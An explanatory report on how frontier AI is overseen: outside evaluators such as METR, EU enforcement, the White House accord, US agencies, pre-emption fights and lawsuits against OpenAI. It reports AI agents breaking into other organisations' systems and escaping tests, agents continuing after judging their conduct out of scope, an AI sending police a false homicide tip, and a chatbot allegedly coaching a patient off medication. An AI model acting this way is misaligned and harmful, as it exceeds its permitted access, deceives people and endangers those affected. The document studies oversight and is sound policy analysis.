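Very few organisations can do this work now, and some already work across most of the industry. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also partners with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR has no power to stop a release, but if insurers, large customers and governments all required a good report from it, it could decide what companies release without any legal authority to do so.

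METR's staff might use such a power well, but they would use it on behalf of people who never chose them. METR's donors could gain influence over an entire industry, and a mistake in one of its methods could affect every laboratory at once. METR writes that much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. If such ambiguous evidence decided whether a company could sell its main product, the company would have a strong reason to court, hire or discredit the evaluators.

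One way to limit this power is to separate fact-finding from deciding what to do. Evaluators would report what a model can do and how sure they are, a different organisation could repeat the most important tests, and a publicly appointed body would decide whether to order a stop and publish its reasons. Only the fact-finding exists so far. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. No outside body had the authority to decide what to do, so the decision stayed with Anthropic.

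## Government regulators and industry self-regulation

A regulator has legal authority that auditors and embedded evaluators lack. It can demand documents that a company has held back, order a repair, fine the company for refusing, or restrict sales of a model. Some regulators also write rules that bind every company in advance. Others issue licences, which require a company to show first that its product is acceptable. Without a licence requirement, a regulator that wants to ban a product must show what is wrong with it.

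The European Union has most of these powers over advanced AI, though it does not license models. The United States has no AI regulator, and in 2026 it relied on older laws, improvised orders and the companies' own promises.

### A European case from first request to court

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The first test of that power concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

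A case usually begins with a request for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the news of the first requests on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent them because it found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. A request must state its purpose and a deadline. The Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request or answering misleadingly, even if the company has followed every other rule.

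If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The company must give these evaluators access to the model and, if they need it, the source code, whereas METR and Apollo have to negotiate for any access.

The Commission can then order the company to comply with the act. If the evaluation raised serious, well-supported concerns about a risk to the EU as a whole, the Commission can order the company to reduce that risk. Where necessary, it can make the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company may avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

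A company that breaks the rules or defies an order faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation in California. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine.

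The company can then sue in the EU's General Court, which can cancel the fine, reduce it or increase it. Suing does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision, but the company can ask a judge to suspend it. Such cases can be very slow. In 2009, the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for breaking competition law, and the EU's highest court confirmed the cancellation of that fine in 2024.

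By early December 2026, neither AI case had got past the first step. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies could argue that the act doesn't cover what happened, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute how far the act reaches. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the office interprets the rules as not applying during testing, but applying once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market.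 Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the incidents instead as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

If the courts accept the official's interpretation, the Commission can act against an unreleased model only after it has escaped. Its strongest order, which requires a company to withdraw a model from sale, would also be of little use against a research prototype that was never sold. The Commission would have to rely on fines and on orders to improve the company's precautions.

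### What it means that the AI Office is part of the Commission

The AI Office is a department of the European Commission, not an independent agency. Its staff investigate, but the Commission makes decisions such as whether to impose fines. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States and funds the growth of Europe's AI industry. The office itself is responsible for promoting AI in Europe as well as policing it.

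The Commission therefore has reasons unrelated to safety to treat a company leniently. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal investigations to add to the tension. There is some evidence that such pressure has an effect. In September 2025 the Commission postponed a competition fine on Google, reportedly because its trade commissioner objected, but it imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later.

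An independent agency would be harder to pressure in this way, but voters would also have less influence over it. The European Parliament can question the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, and dismiss the whole Commission. A panel of independent scientists gives the AI Office some protection. The panel can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and according to Punto Informatico its advice preceded the October requests. An alert doesn't force the Commission to act, but inaction would be harder to defend if the alert became public.

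### The White House Accord

The American government asked the companies to check themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking into systems.
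2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the faults they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards.

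Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor, so six auditors could apply six different tests. As Görgen pointed out, the accord also has no public recipient for the reports and no penalty. Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies met members of the administration's AI task force. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date. This order is odd because auditors could arrive a month before a company has settled the standards they will check. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec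 31*, points out that missing a deadline carries no penalty.

Supporters of self-regulation reasonably argue that it is faster than legislation. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later, whereas the American companies could begin work on the day they signed their accord. The companies also employ most of the people who understand the models, and they can change a testing method within a week if it stops working. A legislature that wrote today's tests into law might oblige companies to keep running them long after better ones existed, and small competitors would feel the cost most. The accord may also be a trial run for a law, since its text includes the words "it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'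 AI development*).

Critics reply that companies are least likely to keep a voluntary promise when doing so would hurt their business most. A company will readily audit a model that it expects to pass, but it may reconsider if the audit threatens to delay a release that its investors are waiting for. Shortly before the signing, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that the public interest needs more protection than companies will provide by themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, see the arrangement as dependent on the public's trust in companies that are racing each other. Even Dario Amodei, who signed, told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

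The arguments about speed and expertise support letting companies design the tests, but not letting a company choose its own examiner and keep the results to itself. The government could let companies write the standards but require them to send every audit report to a public office, which would take very little time.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

An older law may make some of the companies' promises enforceable. It lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company that tells customers an independent auditor checks its models, and then drops the auditor without telling them, might be deceiving them. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which may be difficult if most of them have never heard of it.

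The FTC has been investigating the AI industry since the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and it confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that the commission plans to demand documents and make executives testify. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for the harm when an agent they are testing for hacking ability attacks someone. The commission had not announced any findings by early December.

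These are real powers, and the accord contains nothing like them. But the FTC normally acts after consumers have been harmed, and it has no authority to approve a model before release. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) mentions that FTC investigations can end in civil penalties. For a first offence, though, the commission can usually only order the company to stop, and it can seek penalties only if the company breaks that order or a specific rule.

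The inquiry also extends to METR, so the FTC might obtain evidence METR redacted from its public report at Anthropic's insistence. That would help the investigators, but laboratories may show evaluators less in future if they expect the government to read the evaluators' files.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads President Trump's Super Intelligence Force with three other officials. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists them as Ferguson of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump gave it the aims of keeping America ahead of the world in AI and protecting Americans' interests.

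The group has 120 days from its first official meeting in October to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan reports that at that meeting the group commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Clayton also helps run a working group on the accord.

The task force has no legal power to write rules or issue fines, but it sometimes speaks as if it did. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, the group declared that reporting incidents to the government and repairing the damage were "not optional". VandeHei and Allen call this a striking claim of authority, only weeks after the president had endorsed a voluntary system.

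The Department of Justice could give such demands more weight. In November it announced an AI task force, which National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. The task force organises criminal and civil cases that involve AI. It can ask federal prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation, and again before they bring charges. This should stop two offices from pursuing the same company in conflicting ways. It also gives officials in Washington a chance to slow a case against a company they favour, or to encourage one against a critic.

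AI laboratories have already been subject to government orders that no AI law set out in advance. In the summer of 2026, the White House temporarily banned exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites this ban and the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as the two occasions that summer when fear of cyberattacks pushed officials into "improvised regulation". Officials can issue such orders quickly, which is valuable in an emergency, but the orders leave as much room for favouritism as the task force's unwritten standards for incident reports.

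### Why Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission

The task force's two aims can conflict, because a safety measure that delays an American model may help a Chinese one. Congress gave one agency a similar pair of aims in 1954, when it told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage civilian nuclear power and also to license reactors and keep them safe. By the early 1970s, critics accused the commission of playing down safety problems, including its own researchers' doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems.

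Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, while a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

The split did not immediately solve the problem. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential inquiry found that the new regulator had kept some of the old promotional attitude. More recently, critics have made the opposite complaint, that a regulator with no stake in new reactors blocks too many of them. In 2024 Congress instructed the regulator not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily.

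The Super Intelligence Force is a task force that does not license anything and may not last, so its conflict of aims does less damage today than the Atomic Energy Commission's did. But its recommendations could shape a permanent regulator, and its leaders have other interests in AI. Clayton oversees intelligence agencies that use AI, and Michael works for a department that buys it. Ferguson is investigating companies whose lead over China he is supposed to protect. Sam Altman has also suggested giving the US government a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI, according to VandeHei and Allen. Like the larger public stake that Abdul El-Sayed supports, this would make it more important to have a separate body make safety decisions.

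### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and expects human-level AI within a few years, proposed in July 2026 that an American standards body test the most advanced models before release. Under his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, federal officials would oversee the body and industry would pay for it. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*.

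The body would choose benchmarks and update them as AI improved. Any model that scored above a threshold would count as a frontier model. The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* explains that developers would at first volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before launch. The reviewers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or gets around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

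Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were among those who praised Hassabis' plan for AI standards (Peers, *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). The plan has a chance of becoming policy. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

Foreign developers are a harder problem. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* gives only one reason for them to cooperate, access to the American market, so a Chinese laboratory that sells nothing in America could ignore the American body. China has called for a global organisation open to every country.

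### How FINRA works

Hassabis models his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Firms that deal with the public must generally belong to it and pay its fees. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve most of its rules and can overturn its punishments. People from outside the industry outnumber industry members on its board. Clayton, who chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, knows the arrangement well.

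This design addresses several objections to the White House Accord. Members can't choose a friendlier examiner, they face real penalties, and a public agency can overrule the private body. An AI version could also pay higher salaries than a government office because industry fees would fund it.

But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while only about five organisations build the most capable AI. When FINRA expels a broker, the market hardly changes. If an AI body barred one of five laboratories from releasing its model, the other four would pick up its customers, so the body could be too harsh on a single member. It could also be too gentle on the whole group, because all five would share a reason to weaken any rule that would slow them all. Independent board members would help with both problems, as long as they didn't depend on the laboratories for their next job.

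The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* argues that the plan avoids the charge of regulatory capture because it would exempt models from start-ups and universities below the frontier threshold. But a start-up would lose this exemption once it built a model good enough to threaten the leaders, and would then face tests designed by a body that the leaders had funded. The public agency should therefore have to approve the threshold and the tests.

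### Alpine Securities and the power to expel

The courts have also limited what a private regulator can do by itself. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, for misusing customers' money, and told it to stop. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA accused it of continuing the misuse and tried to expel it through a faster procedure, under which Alpine would have lost its business before the SEC could review the decision.

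In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington blocked FINRA's fast expulsion of Alpine. It held that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body can't put a firm out of business before the government can review the decision. The ruling was preliminary. The court let FINRA continue its case against Alpine and did not decide whether FINRA's other powers were constitutional.

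An AI standards body with the final say over releases would run into the same problem. But government review takes time, and a dangerous model could do harm before the review ends. One solution is to let the private body hold back a release for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, during which a public agency must confirm or lift the hold. This would probably fit the ruling better, because a month's delay is a much milder penalty than expulsion, although no court has considered it. It would also require a public agency that could do what the SEC does for FINRA, and the United States doesn't yet have one for AI.

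### One national regulator or many state ones

American states have passed AI laws while Congress has debated whether to stop them. Federal law can override state law on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. Two Broadband Breakfast articles from November 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, trace the attempts so far to override state AI laws.

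| Date | Attempt to limit state AI laws | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws, and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court ruled on the suits against it |
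| March 2026 | A White House plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not law |
| July 2026 | An FTC proposal to treat state laws as invalid where they conflict with federal rules | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Republican and one Democrat in the House | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting the clause on state laws |

No federal statute yet broadly overrides state AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can override them without Congress. Colorado changed its law without losing in court, which suggests that a threat can still work, though the state's politicians may have had other reasons for the change.

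The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits such as those in Illinois's law, or report incidents. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have limited the ban to three years. In November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, instead proposed "floor preemption", in which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules.

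Technology companies want a single standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that some state laws make companies verify users' ages while others restrict the collection of the data needed to do it. He also thinks conflicting rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that federal pre-emption of state laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035, but that figure depends on its own assumptions about how fast AI will spread. It also counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Those laws cover AI of every kind, so the count is weak evidence of the burden on the few companies at the frontier.

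Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied on the same panel that states had acted because Congress had not. They can try different rules, and Congress can copy the ones that work. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state borders to the federal government, but he objected even to a three-year ban, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

There is a good argument for doing the most technical work nationally, because testing a frontier model takes scarce experts and expensive computers. Fifty state offices could not afford it and would learn little by repeating it. But if a national regulator had sole authority, no state could step in when a company captured it or a president used it against a critic. That risk is greater while the federal officials in charge of AI must also promote it.

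A federal minimum would keep the states as backup regulators, but it would lead to disputes about which rules are stricter. Suppose federal law requires companies to report ten kinds of incident within three days, and a state requires them to report only five of those kinds, but within one day. The state's rule is stricter on timing and looser on coverage, so a court would probably have to decide whether federal law overrides it. Congress could avoid many of these disputes by having strictness judged separately for each requirement. A company would then have to report all ten kinds, five of them within one day and the rest within three.

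Whether Congress will pass any of this is uncertain. Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the incoming House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a federal minimum needs Trump's agreement or many Republican votes. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan support for binding safety rules on frontier developers but expects divided government to make their scope and timing hard to predict. Until a bill passes, the state laws remain in force, and companies that find them too strict can challenge them only in court.

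## Lawsuits and judicial review

A lawsuit lets one injured person demand answers from an AI company without waiting for a regulator. A judge can make the company hand over documents, pay compensation or stop a practice. Courts also review what governments do, so companies, and sometimes citizens, can challenge an order they think is unlawful. Plaintiffs brought dozens of cases against OpenAI in 2026, but none of the main ones has yet produced a verdict on whether the company is liable for what its models do.

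### Who can sue

American federal courts hear cases only from plaintiffs with standing. A plaintiff must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury caused by the defendant that a court order could remedy. Someone who merely thinks an AI company is reckless can't sue it. This rule keeps judges out of general political arguments, but it means a dangerous decision may go unchallenged until it hurts someone.

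Even an injured party may decide not to sue. Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, but it had not sued by the end of September. A nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued instead. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. LASST must show that it was itself injured to use that law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it points to dozens of hours that its staff took from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. LASST may have chosen a state court because California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in 2023, while the US Supreme Court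 rejected a similar argument in 2024.

State attorneys general can sue without showing that they were injured. The Florida Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June under a law that lets his office protect consumers in the public interest. Eight other states followed on 14 October. Each filed in its own courts, but the same outside lawyers helped bring all eight cases, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling customers that its products were safe when they were not. Iowa also makes a claim about the testing of autonomous agents. Most attorneys general are elected, so voters can remove one who abuses this power, but they may also reward one who sues for publicity.

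### What a lawsuit brings into the open

During discovery, each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. This can reveal far more than the short incident reports that California's SB 53 requires.

The best example so far is *Musk v. OpenAI*. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of "stealing a charity" by turning it into a business. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) describes hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes released as evidence, along with Brockman's diaries. The public learned that OpenAI had once considered raising money through a cryptocurrency, and that Musk had discussed a joint bid for the company with Mark Zuckerberg. Little of this concerned the safety of OpenAI's models, because discovery covers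 only what is relevant to the plaintiff's claims.

Companies can ask a judge to keep evidence secret. In February 2026 a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, most of them at a school, and OpenAI now faces 41 lawsuits over the shooting. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the killer's full chat history to stay sealed, arguing that publication could harm a police investigation. The government of British Columbia and the local school district, both plaintiffs, object that this would hide more than 4,000 pages and propose blacking out only the sensitive parts. The publisher of The Wall Street Journal has also asked the judge to open the records, and she is due to hear that request on 17 December.

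Documents that a company publishes voluntarily can become evidence too. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February after ChatGPT allegedly helped her plan to stop taking her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents' lawyers rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for how its models should behave. Users can't override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on medical advice carries less weight. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the protection Wan needed. If this argument succeeds, other companies may publish vaguer rulebooks unless a law requires them to be specific.

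### One accident under three kinds of liability

Suppose an AI company is testing an agent's hacking skills. The agent escapes and wipes a hospital's appointment records, which costs the hospital $2 million. The hospital could sue for negligence, product liability or strict liability, and would have to prove something different for each claim.

To prove negligence, the hospital must show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the loss by that failure. A well-known formula from the American judge Learned Hand compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. If there was a 5 per cent chance of such an escape, the expected loss was $100,000, so under this formula the company was negligent if it could have prevented the escape by spending $50,000 to isolate the test. The hospital would need the company's internal records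 to establish those figures. It might also have to argue that lost data counts as damaged property, since courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

Product liability makes a seller pay for injuries from a defective product. The hospital could sue even though it never bought the agent, but it would have to prove a defect, for instance by showing that a safer design was feasible. However, the company was testing the agent, not selling it, so product liability fits the accident poorly.

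Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would make the company pay for harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to activities such as blasting, which remain seriously risky however careful people are. The rule would suit AI testing in one respect, because nobody yet agrees on what reasonable care means there. It would also make a company consider whether to run a dangerous test at all. But careful developers would pay for accidents during security tests that benefit everyone, so they might run fewer such tests. Extending the rule to AI would be a new step for the courts.

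Since January 2026, California law has barred companies from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously, though they may still argue that they could not have foreseen it. LASST relies on this law, but it must also show that the access was "knowing", because the computer-crime statute it cites forbids only knowing access. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers knew what was happening or deliberately avoided finding out. The complaint also cites METR's finding that some agents reasoned that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". It is unsettled whether an agent's reasoning can count as a company's knowledge, and the answer could decide the case.

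### What the courts have decided so far

| Case | Court | Main legal theories | Position at the latest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | Federal court in Oakland | Breach of charitable trust; unjust enrichment | Judge rejected these claims as too late in May 2026; competition claims continue |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | San Francisco Superior Court | Product liability; negligence; wrongful death | No ruling on liability by August 2026 |
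| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* | San Francisco Superior Court | Product liability | Judge coordinated 12 cases in February 2026; lawyers expect to add more |
| Tumbler Ridge cases | Federal court for northern California | Failure to warn police; defective product | OpenAI asked for dismissal in November 2026 |
| *LASST v. OpenAI* | San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair competition; unauthorised computer access | Filed on 29 September 2026; no reported ruling |
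| Florida's suit against OpenAI | State court in Highlands County | Deceptive and unfair practices | No reported ruling on the injunction by late October 2026 |

Musk lost because he sued too late. He had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. A jury of nine took about 90 minutes to find that both deadlines had passed, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its advisory verdict. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the verdict form required jurors to stop once they found a claim was late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose.

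Musk promised to appeal. He asked the judge to issue a final judgment on the charity claims, because he can't normally appeal them while other parts of the case continue. By October she had not done so, and he had not filed an appeal. The remaining claims concern competition, including whether OpenAI and Microsoft's agreements unfairly shut out rivals such as Musk's AI company. A mediator is trying to settle the whole dispute.

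*Raine v. OpenAI* was the first of the wrongful-death suits against the company. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents blame months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*, OpenAI denies responsibility but says it has since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported. Coordination lets one judge handle the issues the cases share. The suits' common claim is that the product was so dangerous that it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

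The Tumbler Ridge families make a different argument, that OpenAI should have warned the police. OpenAI closed the killer's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, but OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold. A 1976 California ruling requires a psychotherapist to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejects the comparison to a therapist. The company also argues that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech, and that ChatGPT is a "dynamic" online service, not a product.

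If the judge agrees that OpenAI had no duty to warn anyone, the families could lose before they can question the two employees under oath. But a broad duty to warn would give AI companies a reason to read more of their users' conversations and report more of them to the police. A duty limited to cases where staff have already identified a specific, credible threat would add much less surveillance.

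Another federal judge had begun to answer some of these questions in 2025, in a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death. The judge let product-liability claims proceed and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the terms, so no appeals court reviewed those rulings.

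### What a judge can order

Courts can act within days when the request is simple. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT, which she said had fed his delusions about her. About a week after she sued, the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a fuller hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

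Plaintiffs have also asked for much larger orders. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo OpenAI's restructuring and return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit. LASST wants an injunction against unauthorised access to other people's computers. Such access is mostly illegal already, but a company that breaks an injunction is in contempt of court, so the judge can punish it without a new lawsuit.

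Florida's request goes furthest. La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA* reports that Attorney General Uthmeier wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside supervision, and to keep minors off ChatGPT, while the case continues. The request is before a state court in Highlands County, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). A single local judge could delay a product used worldwide. The judge would also have to decide what counts as adequate supervision, which is a regulator's job and needs technical staff that the court doesn't have. A higher court could suspend the order, but an attorney general can choose where to file and may pick a court that seems sympathetic.

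### When the harm is larger than the company

Jay Clayton, who leads President Trump's AI task force, argued in September that consumer-protection and product-liability laws, along with the Department of Justice and other agencies, can already address AI harms, according to Asianet Newsable. He later told an interviewer that developers are responsible if their products hack websites, MeriTalk reported. He has a point about ordinary harms, since the eight states that sued OpenAI in October didn't need a special AI statute. But OpenAI disputes whether ChatGPT is a product, and the courts may take years to settle that. Liability is also a poor deterrent when a company could cause more harm than it could pay for.

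Suppose that a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But if the company has only $200 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its expected liability is just $2 million. A $5 million precaution that removes the risk would look like a waste of money to its shareholders, even though it is worth 20 times its cost. If the catastrophe were bad enough to destroy the courts, the company would pay nothing.

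The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed two ways to make companies take such risks more seriously. The first is compulsory insurance. A company that had to carry more insurance than its assets are worth would bear more of the risk through its premiums, and an insurer might inspect its safety measures before agreeing to cover it. But insurers couldn't cover the whole $10 trillion. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after an accident, and together these provide only about $16 billion. Insurers would also struggle to set a premium for a catastrophe that has never happened.

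Weil also proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses. Punitive damages go beyond the victim's actual loss, and courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Suppose the fault that could cause the $10 trillion catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of first causing a small accident, such as a break-in at a power company that does $10 million of damage. A court could add $9.8 billion in punitive damages for that accident. The expected cost of those damages to the AI company would be $98 million, which brings the earlier $2 million up to the full $100 million. The AI company would then have a reason to fix the fault before anything happened.

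This would be hard under current American law. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's loss, so the $10 million accident would support less than $100 million, about 1 per cent of what Weil's method requires. Legislators can't override that limit because it is constitutional, though they can loosen the ordinary rules on damages. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and a tenfold error would change the award by billions. Some dangerous faults may not cause a smaller accident first. Smaller punitive awards would still improve incentives, and they would be most useful for the kind of accident that has already happened at OpenAI.

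### Challenging governments and regulators

In judicial review, a court checks whether officials had the legal power to act, followed the required procedure and gave rational reasons. If they failed any of these tests, the judge will usually cancel the decision and send it back rather than make a new one. Anthropic has used judicial review against the Pentagon, and AI companies can also use it against EU fines.

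Judicial review restrains regulatory overreach better than it corrects inaction. If a regulator blocks a model, the developer has an obvious injury and can sue at once. If the regulator lets a dangerous model through, a citizen who fears it probably can't show the concrete and imminent injury needed to sue. Since 1985, American courts have also presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law in a particular case. A regulator that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to err toward leniency.

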